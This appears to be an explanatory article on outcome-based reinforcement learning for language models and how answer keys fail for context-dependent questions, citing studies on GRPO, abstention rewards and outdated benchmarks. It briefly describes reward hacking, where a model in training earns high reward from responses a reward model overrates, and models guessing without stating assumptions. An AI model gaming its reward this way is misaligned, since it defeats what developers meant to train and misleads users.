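# Training AI on questions whose right answer depends on context

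## What does outcome-based training need in order to work?

Outcome-based training improves an AI model by rewarding it for its final result, regardless of the steps that led to it. Developers of large language models, the text-producing systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, have relied on it heavily since late 2024, mostly for mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers. Many ordinary questions, such as whether a tenant may withhold rent or when a patient can drive again after an operation, are harder to check this way because they have a right answer only for a particular person in a particular place. A question's *context* is the set of facts about the asker, time, place, purpose and circumstances that determine which answer is right.

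### The training loop

A language model first learns to predict the next piece of text across an enormous body of writing, which enables it to produce plausible answers of very uneven quality. Reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards and needs no worked examples, then improves its answers by repeating the same steps for one prompt after another. The developer gives the model a prompt, such as a sum. The model writes several responses, which differ because it picks each piece of text partly at random. A scorer gives each response a number, called the reward. The training program then adjusts the model's weights, the internal numbers that determine what it writes, to make responses like the high-scoring ones slightly more probable and responses like the low-scoring ones slightly less probable.

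The Chinese company DeepSeek used an unusually simple version of this loop in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). Its researchers took a model trained only to predict text and rewarded it only for giving a correct final answer and for laying out its reasoning separately from that answer. Each training step used 32 questions with 16 attempts at each, and the run lasted 10,400 steps, for a total of about 5.3 million responses. On the 2024 AIME, a hard American mathematics competition for school pupils, the model's accuracy on a single attempt rose from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent. Its responses also grew much longer, and it began checking its own work and trying other approaches, although it was not rewarded specifically for any of these changes.

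### Where the reward comes from

The *verifier* decides whether an answer earns the reward, and it can be a program, a model or a person. People are too slow to score millions of responses one by one. The older solution is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people pick the better response in each pair and developers train a second model, the *reward model*, to predict those picks. The reward model then scores the responses.

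An automatic check does not need a second model. For a mathematics problem, a program extracts the final answer (DeepSeek had its model put it in a box) and compares it with a stored *reference answer*. For a coding problem, it runs the submitted code against a set of tests. *Tulu 3* (2024), which describes an openly documented family of models, named this approach *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards*, or RLVR. Its check gave 10 points for a correct response and nothing otherwise. Its roughly 30,000 prompts were school and competition mathematics problems, plus instructions with constraints that a program can test, such as a length limit. The gains were modest. On a standard set of school word problems, the smaller of the two main models improved from 84.3 to 87.6 per cent, while the larger one stayed at 93.5.

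A reward model can score any response, even a wedding speech, but its score is only a guess at what people would like, and a model in training will eventually find responses that the reward model overrates. Earning a high reward without doing what the reward was meant to measure is called *reward hacking*. DeepSeek kept reward models away from its mathematics and coding problems for this reason. It did use one for general requests, trained on 66,000 pairs of responses judged by an earlier DeepSeek model instead of people, but only for the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 steps, because longer exposure risked reward hacking. *Tulu 3* found that adding a reward model's scores to the automatic check gave noisier results than using the check alone.

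The automatic check is harder to fool, although incomplete tests can let bad code through, but it covers fewer tasks. *DeepSeek-R1* lists writing among the tasks for which a dependable reward is difficult to build, and treats training at scale on such tasks as an open problem. Developers therefore use both automatic checks and human feedback. Lambert's textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, reports that reasoning models trained with a great deal of RLVR still get large amounts of RLHF.

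### One update, worked through

*DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a common method for using rewards to update a model's weights. An earlier method trained an extra model to estimate how well a response should do, and compared each response with that estimate. GRPO saves that computation by comparing each response with the other attempts at the same question.

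Take the sum 17 × 24, with 408 as the reference answer. The model makes eight attempts and gets three right, so the rewards are three 1s and five 0s, and their mean is 3/8, or 0.375. Subtracting the mean gives each correct attempt 1 − 0.375 = +0.625 and each wrong one 0 − 0.375 = −0.375. GRPO then divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, a measure of their spread, which here is about 0.484:

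advantage = (reward − group mean) ÷ group standard deviation

The three correct attempts each get an advantage of about +1.29, and the five wrong ones get about −0.77. The update makes the text of the correct attempts more probable and the text of the wrong ones less probable, within limits on how far a single update can move the model. Correct attempts count for more when they are rare, so if only one of the eight had been right, its advantage would have been about +2.65.

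If all eight attempts fail, every reward equals the mean of 0, so every advantage is 0 and the model learns nothing from them. The same happens if all eight succeed, because every reward again equals the mean. He, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Advantage Collapse in Group Relative Policy Optimization*, trained models of several sizes on mathematics problems and found that 28 to 45 per cent of training batches gave no usable signal for this reason. *DAPO* (2025), a variant of the method, discards such questions and samples more until the batch is full.

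Difficulty therefore matters as much as correctness. A model with a 1 per cent chance of solving a problem will fail all eight attempts about 92 per cent of the time. If its chance is 50 per cent, fewer than one group of attempts in a hundred will be all right or all wrong. The verifier matters too. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026) points out that a verifier that gives nearly every response the same mark leaves the model with almost nothing to learn, however many of the responses were wrong.

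The formula doesn't depend on why a response received a 1. *DeepSeekMath* used scores from a reward model, but the formula works the same way with an answer key. Everything the model learns about right and wrong at this stage has to come from the reward.

### Verifier's law

The AI researcher Jason Wei gave an influential account of which tasks suit outcome-based training in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*. He starts from the fact that some tasks are much easier to check than to do. A sudoku, for example, takes much longer to solve than to check. Other tasks are harder to check than to do. Anyone can propose a diet of bison and broccoli in a sentence, but finding out whether it benefits the general population would take years. Preparation can also make checking easier. Checking a competition problem from scratch takes work, but it is trivial with an answer key.

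His "verifier's law" holds that the ease of training AI on a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is, and that AI will solve every task that is both solvable and easy to verify. He breaks verifiability into five properties:

1. Objective truth: everyone agrees what good solutions are.
2. Speed: checking a solution takes a few seconds.
3. Scale: a computer can check many solutions at the same time.
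4. Low noise: the score follows the real quality of the solution as tightly as possible.
5. Graded reward: solutions to a single problem can be better or worse, beyond just right or wrong.

One of Wei's examples has all five properties: finding the smallest hexagon that will hold eleven unit hexagons. Google's AlphaEvolve system works on problems of this type by generating and testing candidates. The fifth property is the least necessary. Most AI benchmarks mark each answer only as right or wrong, and Wei notes that averaging over many questions still produces a smooth score.

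Wei uses "proportional" loosely, since he measures neither quantity. His evidence is that virtually all the popular benchmarks of the past ten years have the first four properties, and that AI has so far solved most of them. But he also says that a benchmark without those properties would struggle to become popular, which weakens the inference. If researchers mostly measure progress on checkable tasks, the record contains few uncheckable ones for comparison.

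A recent proof shows how far a model and a mathematician can now get when a machine can check their work. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and the company's model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how the prime numbers are distributed. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) reports that the proof runs to about 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every logical step, and that two organisations from the Lean community endorsed it the day after the announcement. Alpöge guided the search himself, so the result doesn't isolate what outcome-based training contributed.

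### Practice as well as checking

Outcome-based training may need more than outcomes that are easy to check. In his June 2026 essay *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argues that a task must also be "grindable". He uses this to explain why models had been so slow to master computer use (operating ordinary websites and programs), even though it is easy to check whether an item was ordered or a tax return was submitted. Models learn so little from each attempt that they need a great many, run in parallel from the same starting point, in a simulator that behaves identically each time. Coding allows this because a developer can give a thousand copies of a model a thousand identical copies of a software project. But if a developer sends a thousand copies through the same Amazon checkout, Amazon will detect the bots and block them.

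Patel acknowledges that computer use has other problems, such as a shortage of good visual training data, but he expects it to be solved once AI can build faithful replicas of common websites. He is more worried about tasks like winning a court case, building a business or getting a candidate elected. Each attempt happens once, in the real world, over months or years, and nobody can return to an earlier point and try again to find out which action made the difference.

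This seems right, if incomplete, and DeepSeek's experience supports it. Software engineering tasks come with tests, yet *DeepSeek-R1* reports little improvement on them over the company's previous model, because each evaluation took so long that the researchers had not applied large-scale reinforcement learning extensively to these tasks. Wei's speed and scale properties partly overlap with Patel's condition, but they concern checking an answer, while Patel's condition concerns the attempt itself.

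He leaves open whether enough practice in simulators would carry over to tasks that nobody can simulate. If it does, his condition matters less for any single task, though the practice tasks would still need verifiers.

### The property that context threatens

Questions whose answers depend on context have almost the reverse of Patel's problem. Consider "Is it legal to record a phone call without telling the other person?" A model can attempt this question a million times in an afternoon, from the same starting point and at little cost, and a program can compare each answer with a stored "yes" or "no" in microseconds. The difficulty is choosing which answer to store. Recording is legal for a call within New York, where one party's consent is enough, but not for a confidential call within California. A lawyer in each state could write an answer key that contradicts the other's without either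 making a mistake.

So the property at risk is the first on Wei's list, that everyone agrees on what a good solution is. The lawyers agree about the law and would give the same answer if they knew where the call takes place. Their answer keys conflict because the question leaves out a fact that the answer depends on. This differs from tasks on which competent experts would still disagree if they had all the facts.

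A faster or larger checker won't fix an answer key that ignores context. Such a key also makes the training signal noisy, and more data won't help because the errors never average out. A key written for California, for example, marks a correct New York answer wrong every time.

A more capable checker doesn't obviously help either. In *Expanding RL with Verifiable Rewards Across Diverse Domains*, Su, Yu and colleagues (2025) found that only 60.3 per cent of the reference answers to real examination questions in mathematics, and 45.4 per cent across many subjects, were single numbers or expressions that simple rules can check with relative ease. For the rest, they had a language model compare each response with an expert's written answer. Two quite different models agreed closely, with scores above 0.86 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. This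 agreement was only about whether the response matched the reference answer, not whether the reference answer was right for the person asking. Examination questions rarely require that second check, because examiners try to write questions that have one answer.

Lean confirms only that each step of a proof follows. On the day of the announcement, Yates (2026) explained in *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths* that experts still had to confirm that the theorem proved in Lean was the one people meant. They could do that for the Riemann hypothesis because mathematicians share a single precise statement of it, but the phone-call question has no such statement until somebody names the state.

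In *Tulu 3*, the check takes two inputs, the prompt and the response. Su and colleagues add a third, the reference answer. Facts about the situation can affect the reward only if someone has written them into one of these inputs.

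## In what ways can a right answer depend on context?

An answer key for arithmetic pairs each question with one answer. A correct key for the phone-call question also needs a column for the place of the call, and several rows for the same question. *SituatedQA* (Zhang and Choi, 2021) defines a question as context-dependent if asking it in at least two different contexts gives different answers. Zhang and Choi studied only dates and places, but the definition works for any fact that changes the answer. A question is *underspecified* if its wording leaves out context needed to settle the answer.

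Correctness then has three inputs:

correct(question, answer, context) = 1 if the answer is right in that context, and 0 if not

When a yes-or-no question leaves out context that changes the answer, neither "yes" nor "no" is right for everyone who asks. Suppose that of every 100 people who ask whether they may record a call without telling the other person, 60 mean a call within New York and 40 mean a confidential call within California. "Yes" is right for the 60 and "no" for the 40, so a stored "yes" or "no" can be right at most 60 per cent of the time, however well its author knows the law. Someone who knows where each call takes place can be right all 100 times. The reply "yes in New York, no in California" is also right for everybody, but a program looking for an exact match with "yes" would reject it.

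### What a sentence means and what a speaker says with it

The philosopher David Kaplan described this kind of dependence by separating two sorts of meaning, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains in *Indexicals*. A sentence's *character* is its standing meaning, set by the conventions of the language, and its *content* is what a speaker says by using it on a particular occasion. If Mary and John each say "I am a philosopher", they use the same sentence with the same character, but each makes a claim about a different person, so Mary may be right and John wrong.

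The context and the character of a sentence therefore determine its content, and the facts then determine whether that content is true. A model can go wrong at either step. One of Zhang and Choi's questions asks who made the most three-point shots in the NBA, the American basketball league. The right answer was Reggie Miller in 2005 and Ray Allen in 2014. A model that answered "Reggie Miller" in 2014 might have taken the question to be about an earlier year, or interpreted the question correctly but lacked the newer fact. A check on the final answer would give it 0 in both cases.

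Kaplan's main examples were words such as "I", "here" and "tomorrow", which philosophers call indexicals. They differ from ambiguous words such as "bank", which have a small, fixed number of meanings, so that an answer key could hold one answer for each. The indexical "you" has a single meaning but can refer to anybody, so an answer key could not list every possible answer.

Another philosopher, John Perry, distinguished two kinds of indexicals. Someone who knows the meaning of "tomorrow" and the date can work out which day a speaker is talking about, but to interpret "she" or "this man", they also need to know whom the speaker has in mind. A developer can automatically log the date of every question, but not what the person asking had in mind. Many ordinary words also seem to depend on what the speaker has in mind. "Ready" can mean ready for work or ready for a party, and someone who is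 tall for a philosopher may not be tall for a basketball player.

### When the standard moves

Contextualists about knowledge think that what "know" means also depends on context. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Contextualism* (2007, last revised August 2026) retells a case by Stewart Cohen. At Los Angeles airport, a passenger named Smith looks at his itinerary and says he knows that the flight to New York stops in Chicago. Two other travellers, who have an important business contact to meet at the Chicago airport, overhear him and realise that the itinerary could contain a misprint. They agree that Smith doesn't really know, and go to ask the airline. A contextualist can say that Smith and the two travellers are all right, because Smith needs better evidence to count as "knowing" when more is at stake for whoever is speaking.

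According to contextualists, Smith and the travellers are using the same word to make different claims, just as Mary and John did with "I", so there is no single claim that is true for Smith and false for the others.

"Safe" looks like an easier case than "know", though philosophers have argued far more about "know". A slightly wobbly ladder may be safe for changing a light bulb at home and unsafe on a building site where people climb it all day. The ladder is the same, but the people asking about it need different things from it and accept different risks.

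Many philosophers resist this approach. Herman Cappelen and Ernie Lepore hold that the content of "Mary is tall" never varies, and that speakers use the sentence to convey something richer, such as that Mary is tall for a philosopher. Kent Bach and Scott Soames treat "every" in the same way, so that "Every student has a pencil" is literally about all the students in the universe, although a teacher who says it asserts only that the students in her class have pencils. Some critics of contextualism about "know" give a similar account of the airport case. They say that Smith does know and the travellers' denial is literally false, but that it conveys the truth that his evidence isn't good enough for them to stop checking.

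The critics also point to how people react when a word's context-dependence is explained to them. If two people argue over whether Kansas is flat, and learn that one meant "has few mountains" and the other meant "has no hills at all", they will quickly agree that both were right. Disputes about knowledge often don't end this way. Many people who hear the contextualist explanation still think that Smith and the travellers contradict each other. Cohen replies that some kinds of context-dependence are harder to notice than others. The objection seems to have force for "know", but much less for "safe", since "safe for what?" is a normal response.

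An answer key would have problems on either theory. Both sides agree that the teacher wants to hear about her own class, so a useful reply depends on which class it is. If Bach and Soames are right about the literal meaning, a strictly literal answer key would give "no" for every classroom.

### What a fuller question would settle

The argument about Kansas suggests sorting questions by whether well-informed people agree on the answer once the question includes the missing facts.

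The right answer can depend on **time and place**. Zhang and Choi give the example "When was the last time states were created?" The answer is 1959 for the United States and 1 October 1996 for Nigeria, so naming the country determines which is right. A model still has to know the answer, and the models Zhang and Choi tested in 2021 were 10 percentage points less accurate for rarely mentioned places than for commonly mentioned ones.

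People don't always notice when an answer depends on place. "August is a summer month" is true only in the northern hemisphere, but many people never think of this because nearly everyone they discuss the seasons with lives in the same hemisphere. A team writing an answer key in one office could easily make the same mistake.

Some sentences can't be checked until we know who or what they refer to. UT Austin's *Situated Truth*, a page from a logic textbook, gives the example "The principal is from Kansas". Inside a school, everybody knows who "the principal" is, but elsewhere someone has to name the school or the person before the sentence can be checked. The textbook assumes that all such gaps have been filled before the logic starts. It also points out that they are rare in mathematics, where a sentence like "5 is a prime number" is true regardless of speaker, date or place. Mathematics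 is also where developers have had most of their success with outcome-based training.

**The asker's needs.** *Contextualized Evaluations* (Malaviya, Chang and colleagues, 2024) uses the question "Is coffee good for you?" A reply about antioxidants and alertness might suit many people but be unacceptable for someone with hypertension (high blood pressure). Adding "I have hypertension" to the question helps, but other facts could matter too. The researchers had language models write follow-up questions for similar queries and kept only those that three models all judged important. On average, about nine remained per query. If each had just two possible answers, nine questions would produce 512 different contexts.

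A complete enough question would have a right answer, at least on the medical facts, but the asker may not be able to write such a question. Malaviya and colleagues note that people leave out context partly to save time and partly because they are unsure what information they need. For example, a person who doesn't know that blood pressure matters has no reason to mention it.

A right answer can depend on the **standard of precision or risk** being applied. "Is pi 3.14?" is easy to clarify by specifying the precision, since the answer is yes to two decimal places and no for the exact value. "Is this ladder safe?" is harder to clarify. A fuller version might be "Is the chance of this ladder failing during one climb by a 90-kilogram person below one in a million?", and engineers could in principle agree on the answer. But somebody has to choose the threshold, and few people who ask about a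 ladder could say what risk they accept. Choosing it for them, or for their employees, is partly a decision about values.

**Conditions.** Another query in the same study asks how long it will take for a child to speak with therapy. A parent could add the child's age and diagnosis, but may not have decided how often the child will attend. In that case, the best answer is a *conditional claim*, a claim that something holds if a stated condition holds. For example, the answer might be one length of time if the child goes every week and another if the child goes only occasionally. Adding the condition makes it clear which claim the parent is asking for, but if the child never attends weekly, nobody can score the first claim by waiting to see what happens.

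People can disagree about an answer because their values differ. Two people could agree on what every twentieth-century philosopher wrote and whom each influenced, and still disagree about which was the greatest. We could check which one scholars cite most, but that would answer a different question.

Disagreements about taste often matter less than disagreements about morality. The linguist Peter Lasersohn holds that "tasty" has the same content for everybody but that its truth varies with the standards of taste of whoever is judging. Someone who asks for a dinner recommendation will usually be satisfied with an answer that is right by their own standards, and a fuller description of what they like would help. But someone who asks whether it is wrong to lie to a dying friend usually wants more than to hear their own opinion repeated. More facts about the friend may change the answer, but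 they won't settle the question between people who weigh honesty and kindness differently.

One question can belong to several of these kinds. "What is the best team in the league?" doesn't name the league, and even if it did, fans would still disagree about whether "best" means the most points or the most attractive play.

### Checks that are expensive, slow or dangerous

Many tasks are hard to check for reasons that have nothing to do with context. The essay *benchmarking real work* calls a task "fuzzy" to the degree that it is hard to evaluate, which may be because the goal is unclear or because it is hard to find out whether anyone achieved a clear goal. Others use *fuzzy task* only for a task without clear criteria for success, on which competent experts may disagree. That narrower definition is more useful here, because more money or patience can often make it possible to check a clear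 goal but can't clarify an unclear one.

One way to separate the two is to ask whether the question would have one right answer if the checker had unlimited money and time and couldn't cause any harm. Whether a particular steel cable will last thirty years in seawater passes this test. Nobody can reward an answer today, but in thirty years the cable will either have broken or not. Whether a bridge would survive a severe earthquake also passes, although the most direct check could destroy the bridge.

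Some checks are also dangerous. *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities* discusses research on alignment, which means making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. The most direct way to find out whether an AI far more capable than people is aligned would be to release it and watch, but if it turned out to be misaligned, releasing it would be catastrophic. The essay also raises doubts about milder substitutes, such as rewarding research because it looks good to human evaluators. The lack of a safe way to learn the answer is a serious obstacle to outcome-based training, but the answer doesn't depend on who is asking.

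The phone-call question is the other way round, since checking an answer is easy once the asker has named the state.

A question can have many right answers without depending on context. In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, Wei gives the example "Name a Dutch soccer player". Thousands of names would be correct, and he points out that even with a list of famous players, some answers would take work to check. But a correct name is correct no matter who asks, so a verifier needs a longer list but no information about the asker.

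The difficulties can also occur together. Even if someone paid for a long trial of Wei's bison-and-broccoli diet and the diet proved good for people on average, a person with kidney disease would still need a different study, or at least a doctor's opinion on whether the result applied to them.

### How common is it?

The best early estimate comes from NQ-Open, a standard test set of questions that people typed into Google and that Wikipedia can answer briefly. Zhang and Choi found that about 16.5 per cent of these questions had answers that depended on when or where somebody asked them. The figure is old, covers only these two kinds of context, and probably understates how many questions depend on place. Questions that depend on time had survived in the existing datasets because annotators wrote down the current answer. But annotators had often rejected questions that depend on place, because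 they couldn't agree on which place to assume. These questions were so scarce that Zhang and Choi had to make their own by deleting place names from other questions.

If the builders of any question set throw out questions that lack a single agreed answer, the set will make context-dependence look rarer than it is among the questions people really ask.

Dating an answer may not be enough to keep an answer key correct, because how quickly the answer changes can also depend on circumstances. In *How often do Answers Change?*, Piryani, Mert and Jatowt (2026) sorted 4,031 questions into twelve classes by how soon the answer was likely to change, from within an hour to never. They labelled 1,121 of the questions, or 28 per cent, as ones that move between classes. For example, the answer to "Who is leading the Olympic medal table?" can change within hours during the Games and then stays the same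 until the next ones. A developer who updates the answer key once a month would keep this answer correct between Games, but it would often be out of date during them.

That 28 per cent is not an estimate of how common such questions are in general, because the researchers took many of their questions from datasets about time and had a language model write others that were meant to be time-sensitive. Language models also supplied the labels. One model classified each question 13 times, and the researchers counted a question as variable if the replies fell into more than one class, so some of the 1,121 may reflect the model's inconsistency. They also discarded questions that a majority of three other models called variable if all 13 replies agreed, which has the opposite effect. When people checked a balanced sample of 240 questions, the labels matched their judgements 78 per cent of the time.

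Malaviya and colleagues studied queries closer to what people ask chatbots. They sampled 3,580 queries from five sets used to test language models, including 2,500 from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare the replies of two chatbots. They then had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, give each query one or more labels, so the labels' shares add up to more than 100 per cent.

| Label | Example | Share of queries |
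|---|---|---|
| Incomplete: essential information is missing | What is the best team in the league? | 18.27% |
| Ambiguous: the wording has several meanings | What is a transformer? | 1.87% |
| Subjective: the answer rests on opinions or values | Who is the greatest philosopher from the 20th century? | 18.69% |
| Open-ended: many detailed answers are possible | Can you summarize recent work on mRNAs? | 76.17% |
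| Closed-ended: the answer is short and specific | What is the capital of France? | 27.46% |

The largest number, the share of open-ended queries, is the easiest to misread, because an open-ended query may have many good answers whatever the context, as "Name a Dutch soccer player" does. Context often does matter, but only to part of the answer. In the researchers' example, a good explanation of how antibiotics work against bacteria depends on how much biology the reader knows, though the biology itself stays the same. The share of incomplete queries is too narrow a measure of context dependence, since a question can depend on context and still read as complete, as the one about coffee does.

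Another of their results is probably more informative. They had three language models label whether each of 3,580 queries needed more context before anyone could answer it, and all three labelled the same 1,881 (about 53 per cent) as needing it. The models may have applied this label somewhat too often, since people who reviewed a sample of the models' follow-up questions considered only about 76 per cent of them important. Even so, the share is large enough to affect how developers compare models. In the same study, giving graders the context sometimes reversed which of two models scored higher.

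The gap between 16.5 and 53 per cent arises partly because Zhang and Choi counted only time and place, while the three models could count anything from a medical condition to a preferred length. The questions also differed. Many of the Google questions ask for a name, a date or a number, while people ask chatbots for help with things like travel plans and their children's speech therapy. Neither figure covers the questions that developers use for RLVR, where the share is presumably lower because developers choose questions with one stored answer. But a question with one stored answer may still have other right answers, and the share will tend to rise as developers extend this training from mathematics to everyday questions.

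## What does a model learn when one fixed answer is rewarded?

Suppose a developer trains a model on the question "Which side of the road should I drive on?", using an answer key written by people in many countries. Each training example has one stored answer, which is "right" in 70 per cent of examples and "left" in the rest. The prompt never says which country the asker is in. A program gives a reward of 1 to a response that exactly matches the stored answer, and 0 to anything else.

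A model that always says "right" earns 0.7 on average, and one that always says "left" earns 0.3. If it says "right" with probability *p* and "left" otherwise, its average reward is

0.7*p* + 0.3(1 − *p*) = 0.3 + 0.4*p*

The average reward keeps rising as the model says "right" more often, so training converges on always saying "right". Mixing the answers in their true proportions earns only 0.58 on average. "Right in France, left in Britain" is correct for both countries, but it earns 0 because it never matches the stored answer.

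GRPO's updates push the model towards the more common stored answer. Suppose a model makes eight attempts, of which four say "right", two say "left" and two name both cases. When the stored answer is "right", the four matching attempts get an advantage of +1 and the other four get −1. When it is "left", the two matching attempts get +1.73 and the other six get −0.58. If the stored answer is "right" 70% of the time and "left" 30% of the time, the average advantage is about +0.53 for "right", −0.18 for "left" and −0.87 for naming both cases, so training discourages the best reply most. Once all eight attempts say "right", their rewards are equal and the training signal cannot bring the other replies back.

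Rewarding one fixed answer changes the model's reply when nobody mentions a place. The model may still answer correctly that the British drive on the left when a user mentions London, so the change doesn't mean it has lost that fact.

### The general rule and its assumptions

The asker's country is an example of *hidden context*, meaning context that affected a reference answer but is not recorded in the training data. When hidden context varies, training favours the reply most likely to match the stored answer, given what the prompt does reveal:

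favoured reply = the reply *a* with the highest P(stored answer = *a* | prompt)

The model can use small clues in the prompt. If questions that mention a "motorway" mostly come from Britain, it can learn to answer those with "left". The probabilities it learns come from the training examples, not from the people who later use the model. If everyone who wrote the answer key lived in Ohio, "right" would match it every time, whatever share of users drive on the left.

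The rule holds if the verifier accepts one answer per example and rewards every match equally, the model tries the favoured reply often enough to find it, and training maximises the average reward. The last condition is often only roughly true, because many developers add a penalty for moving too far from the starting model. In the standard form of this penalty, with strength β, the best ratio of "right" to "left" is the starting ratio multiplied by *e* to the power 0.4/β. With β at 0.1 and equal starting odds, that is about 55 to 1, so the model still answers "left", but in fewer than one reply in fifty.

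*Rate or Fate?* (2026) gives a related condition for verifiers that make mistakes. The result of training depends on the chance that a correct answer is rewarded minus the chance that a wrong one is. If the difference is positive, training eliminates wrong answers, and if it is negative, wrong answers replace correct ones. Experiments on programming tasks, with errors deliberately added to the verifier, also found that the outcome reversed at zero. In the driving example, counting only the replies "right" and "left", the difference is 0.7 − 0.3 = +0.4 for a driver in France and −0.4 for a driver in Britain, so training with the same verifier eliminates the wrong answer for the driver in France and the correct answer for the driver in Britain.

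There is some evidence of narrowing on real tasks too. *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (2026) compares two kinds of training on medical diagnosis, where several conditions may fit the same symptoms. Models trained to give a set of answers produced nearly twice as many different diagnoses as models trained to give one.

### Answer keys that go out of date

An answer key can also be right for everyone when it is written and become wrong later. Jiang, Chang and colleagues (*When Benchmarks Age*, 2025) checked for this in five popular sets of factual questions, released between 2017 and 2023. They used a language model to pick out the questions whose answers can change, searched the web for the current answers on 18 and 19 July 2025, and compared these with the stored ones. Between 24 and 64 per cent of the stored answers to time-sensitive questions were out of date. One set from 2023 still gave China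 as the most populous country, although India had overtaken it.

They then tested eight models on the questions. Between 8 and 24 per cent of the replies to time-sensitive questions, depending on the model and the question set, agreed with the current answer but contradicted the stored one, so the answer key marked these up-to-date replies wrong.

These percentages describe only the time-sensitive questions, which made up between 2 and 20 per cent of each set. This implies that roughly 1 to 9 per cent of all the answers in each set were out of date. The 64 per cent figure for BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, looks high, because it would mean that nearly two thirds of the time-sensitive answers flipped in about six years. Some of the apparent changes are probably search errors, since only about 90 per cent of the retrieved answers were accurate in a sample that people checked. BoolQ also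 supplies a passage with each question, and a stored answer may still be right according to its passage even if the facts have since changed.

Jiang and colleagues studied evaluation and did not train any models on the old answers. In an evaluation, a stale answer only lowers a good model's score, but as a reward it would change the model. If one attempt in eight gives the old answer, "China", and the rest give "India", the update strongly favours the "China" attempt. If all eight give "India", the stale answer only wastes computation. A stale key therefore does the most harm where the model still sometimes gives the old answer.

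The damage might be limited to one false fact about population, or the model might pick up a broader habit of answering as though it were still 2023. The study can't show which would happen, but this probably depends on how many of the training examples are outdated in the same way.

### Guessing when the question is incomplete

If training rewards matching the answer key but not pointing out missing information, we would expect models to guess when a question leaves something out. Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026), in *Wrong with Confidence*, tested five models with publicly available weights on such questions. They wrote 142 factual questions in two versions, one complete and one that didn't identify the person or thing it was about, and kept the same answer key for both. For example, "Of which tribe of Red Indians was Geronimo a chief?" became "Of which tribe was this chief?"

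The models asked for clarification or declined on 33.7 per cent of the incomplete questions. They answered the rest, and 52.0 per cent of those answers were wrong, compared with 39.1 per cent on the complete versions. The models stated whom or what they had assumed, or noted that something was missing, in only 27 of the 471 answers. Hedges such as "I think" also gave little warning. They appeared in 27.3 per cent of wrong answers to incomplete questions and 22.3 per cent of wrong answers to complete ones, a difference small enough to be chance.

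Some of the replies counted as wrong in the 52.0 per cent may have been right about somebody else. "Lakota" would be a correct answer about Sitting Bull, but the answer key for "this chief" still lists Apache. Fourteen of the questions also referred to multiple-choice options that the models never saw. Without those questions, the error rates were 34.1 and 48.8 per cent. The missing detail mainly reduced the number of correct answers. The models so often asked or declined that the share of all prompts ending in a wrong answer fell slightly, from 38.5 to 34.5 per cent.

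The 27 disclosures are harder to explain away, because a model can state its assumption whatever the answer key is. The result is consistent with the account of guessing, but it does not show that the reward caused the guessing, because Sadi and colleagues did not compare models before and after outcome-based training.

The study's two human raters agreed closely, but both marked many requests for the missing information as incorrect, although the written rules said to count them as abstentions. The researchers had to relabel 247 replies. Using the original labels as rewards would have penalized models for asking, much as an exact-match grader would.

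### Paying a model to abstain

If a correct answer earns 1 and anything else earns 0, a guess never scores lower than "I don't know". The obvious fix is to penalize wrong answers. Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025) call their version Reinforced Hesitation in *Honesty over Accuracy*. A correct answer earns +1, "I don't know" earns 0 and a wrong answer earns −λ. The developer sets λ according to how much harm an error does.

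If the model's chance of being right is *q*, answering earns *q* − λ(1 − *q*) on average. This is more than the 0 for abstaining when

*q* > λ/(1 + λ)

With λ = 1, the model should answer if it is more than 50 per cent likely to be right. With λ = 10, the threshold is about 91 per cent, and with λ = 0, any guess is worth making.

Mohamadi and colleagues first tried telling 11 leading models about the penalty. The models typically abstained on fewer than 1 per cent of questions, even when the penalty for a wrong answer was 100 times the reward for a right one. Training worked much better. On logic puzzles about people who always lie or always tell the truth, a small model trained with λ = 0 gave wrong answers about 15 per cent of the time, while λ of 1, 2 or 5 reduced this to below 2 per cent. The model abstained on 60 to 95 per cent of the hard puzzles but on about 10 per cent or fewer of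 the easy ones, so it had learned something about which puzzles it could solve. At λ = 20 it abstained on every puzzle.

The trade-off was milder in competition-style mathematics. Raising λ from 0 to 10 reduced wrong answers from 11.4 to 2.75 per cent, but the model then declined to answer about 34 per cent of the problems. Setting λ to 1 looks better for many uses, with 6.25 per cent of answers wrong and 87.6 per cent correct.

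Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *TruthRL*, used the same reward with λ = 1 on factual questions. In their main test, they gave search results to an 8-billion-parameter model with each question. They also trained a version with a two-valued reward, which gave −1 to both abstentions and wrong answers.

| Training | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48.8% | 43.5% | 7.7% |
| Two-valued reward | 60.3% | 39.5% | 0.2% |
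| Three-valued reward | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |

The two-valued reward produced the most correct answers and nearly eliminated "I don't know". The three-valued reward produced accuracy 3.7 points lower and roughly half as many errors. It raised the model's truthfulness score (the share of correct answers minus the share of wrong ones) from 5.3 to 37.2.

This success depended on the verifier. Wei and colleagues had used a language model to decide whether each answer was correct. When they replaced it with simple matching rules, the trained model abstained on nearly everything, getting 3.6 per cent of the questions wrong and essentially none right. The rules probably rejected correct answers that were phrased differently from the stored one, so the model was rarely rewarded for answering correctly and learned to abstain. An answer key that ignores context could have the same effect by marking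 correct answers wrong.

### Setting the threshold by instruction

The right amount of caution depends on context, since a wrong guess in a pub quiz does much less harm than a wrong dose of medicine. Training a separate model for every level of risk would be clumsy. Mohamadi and colleagues tried stating λ in the prompt of a single model, but its abstention rate changed by only 8 percentage points across the range of λ, compared with 34 for separately trained models.

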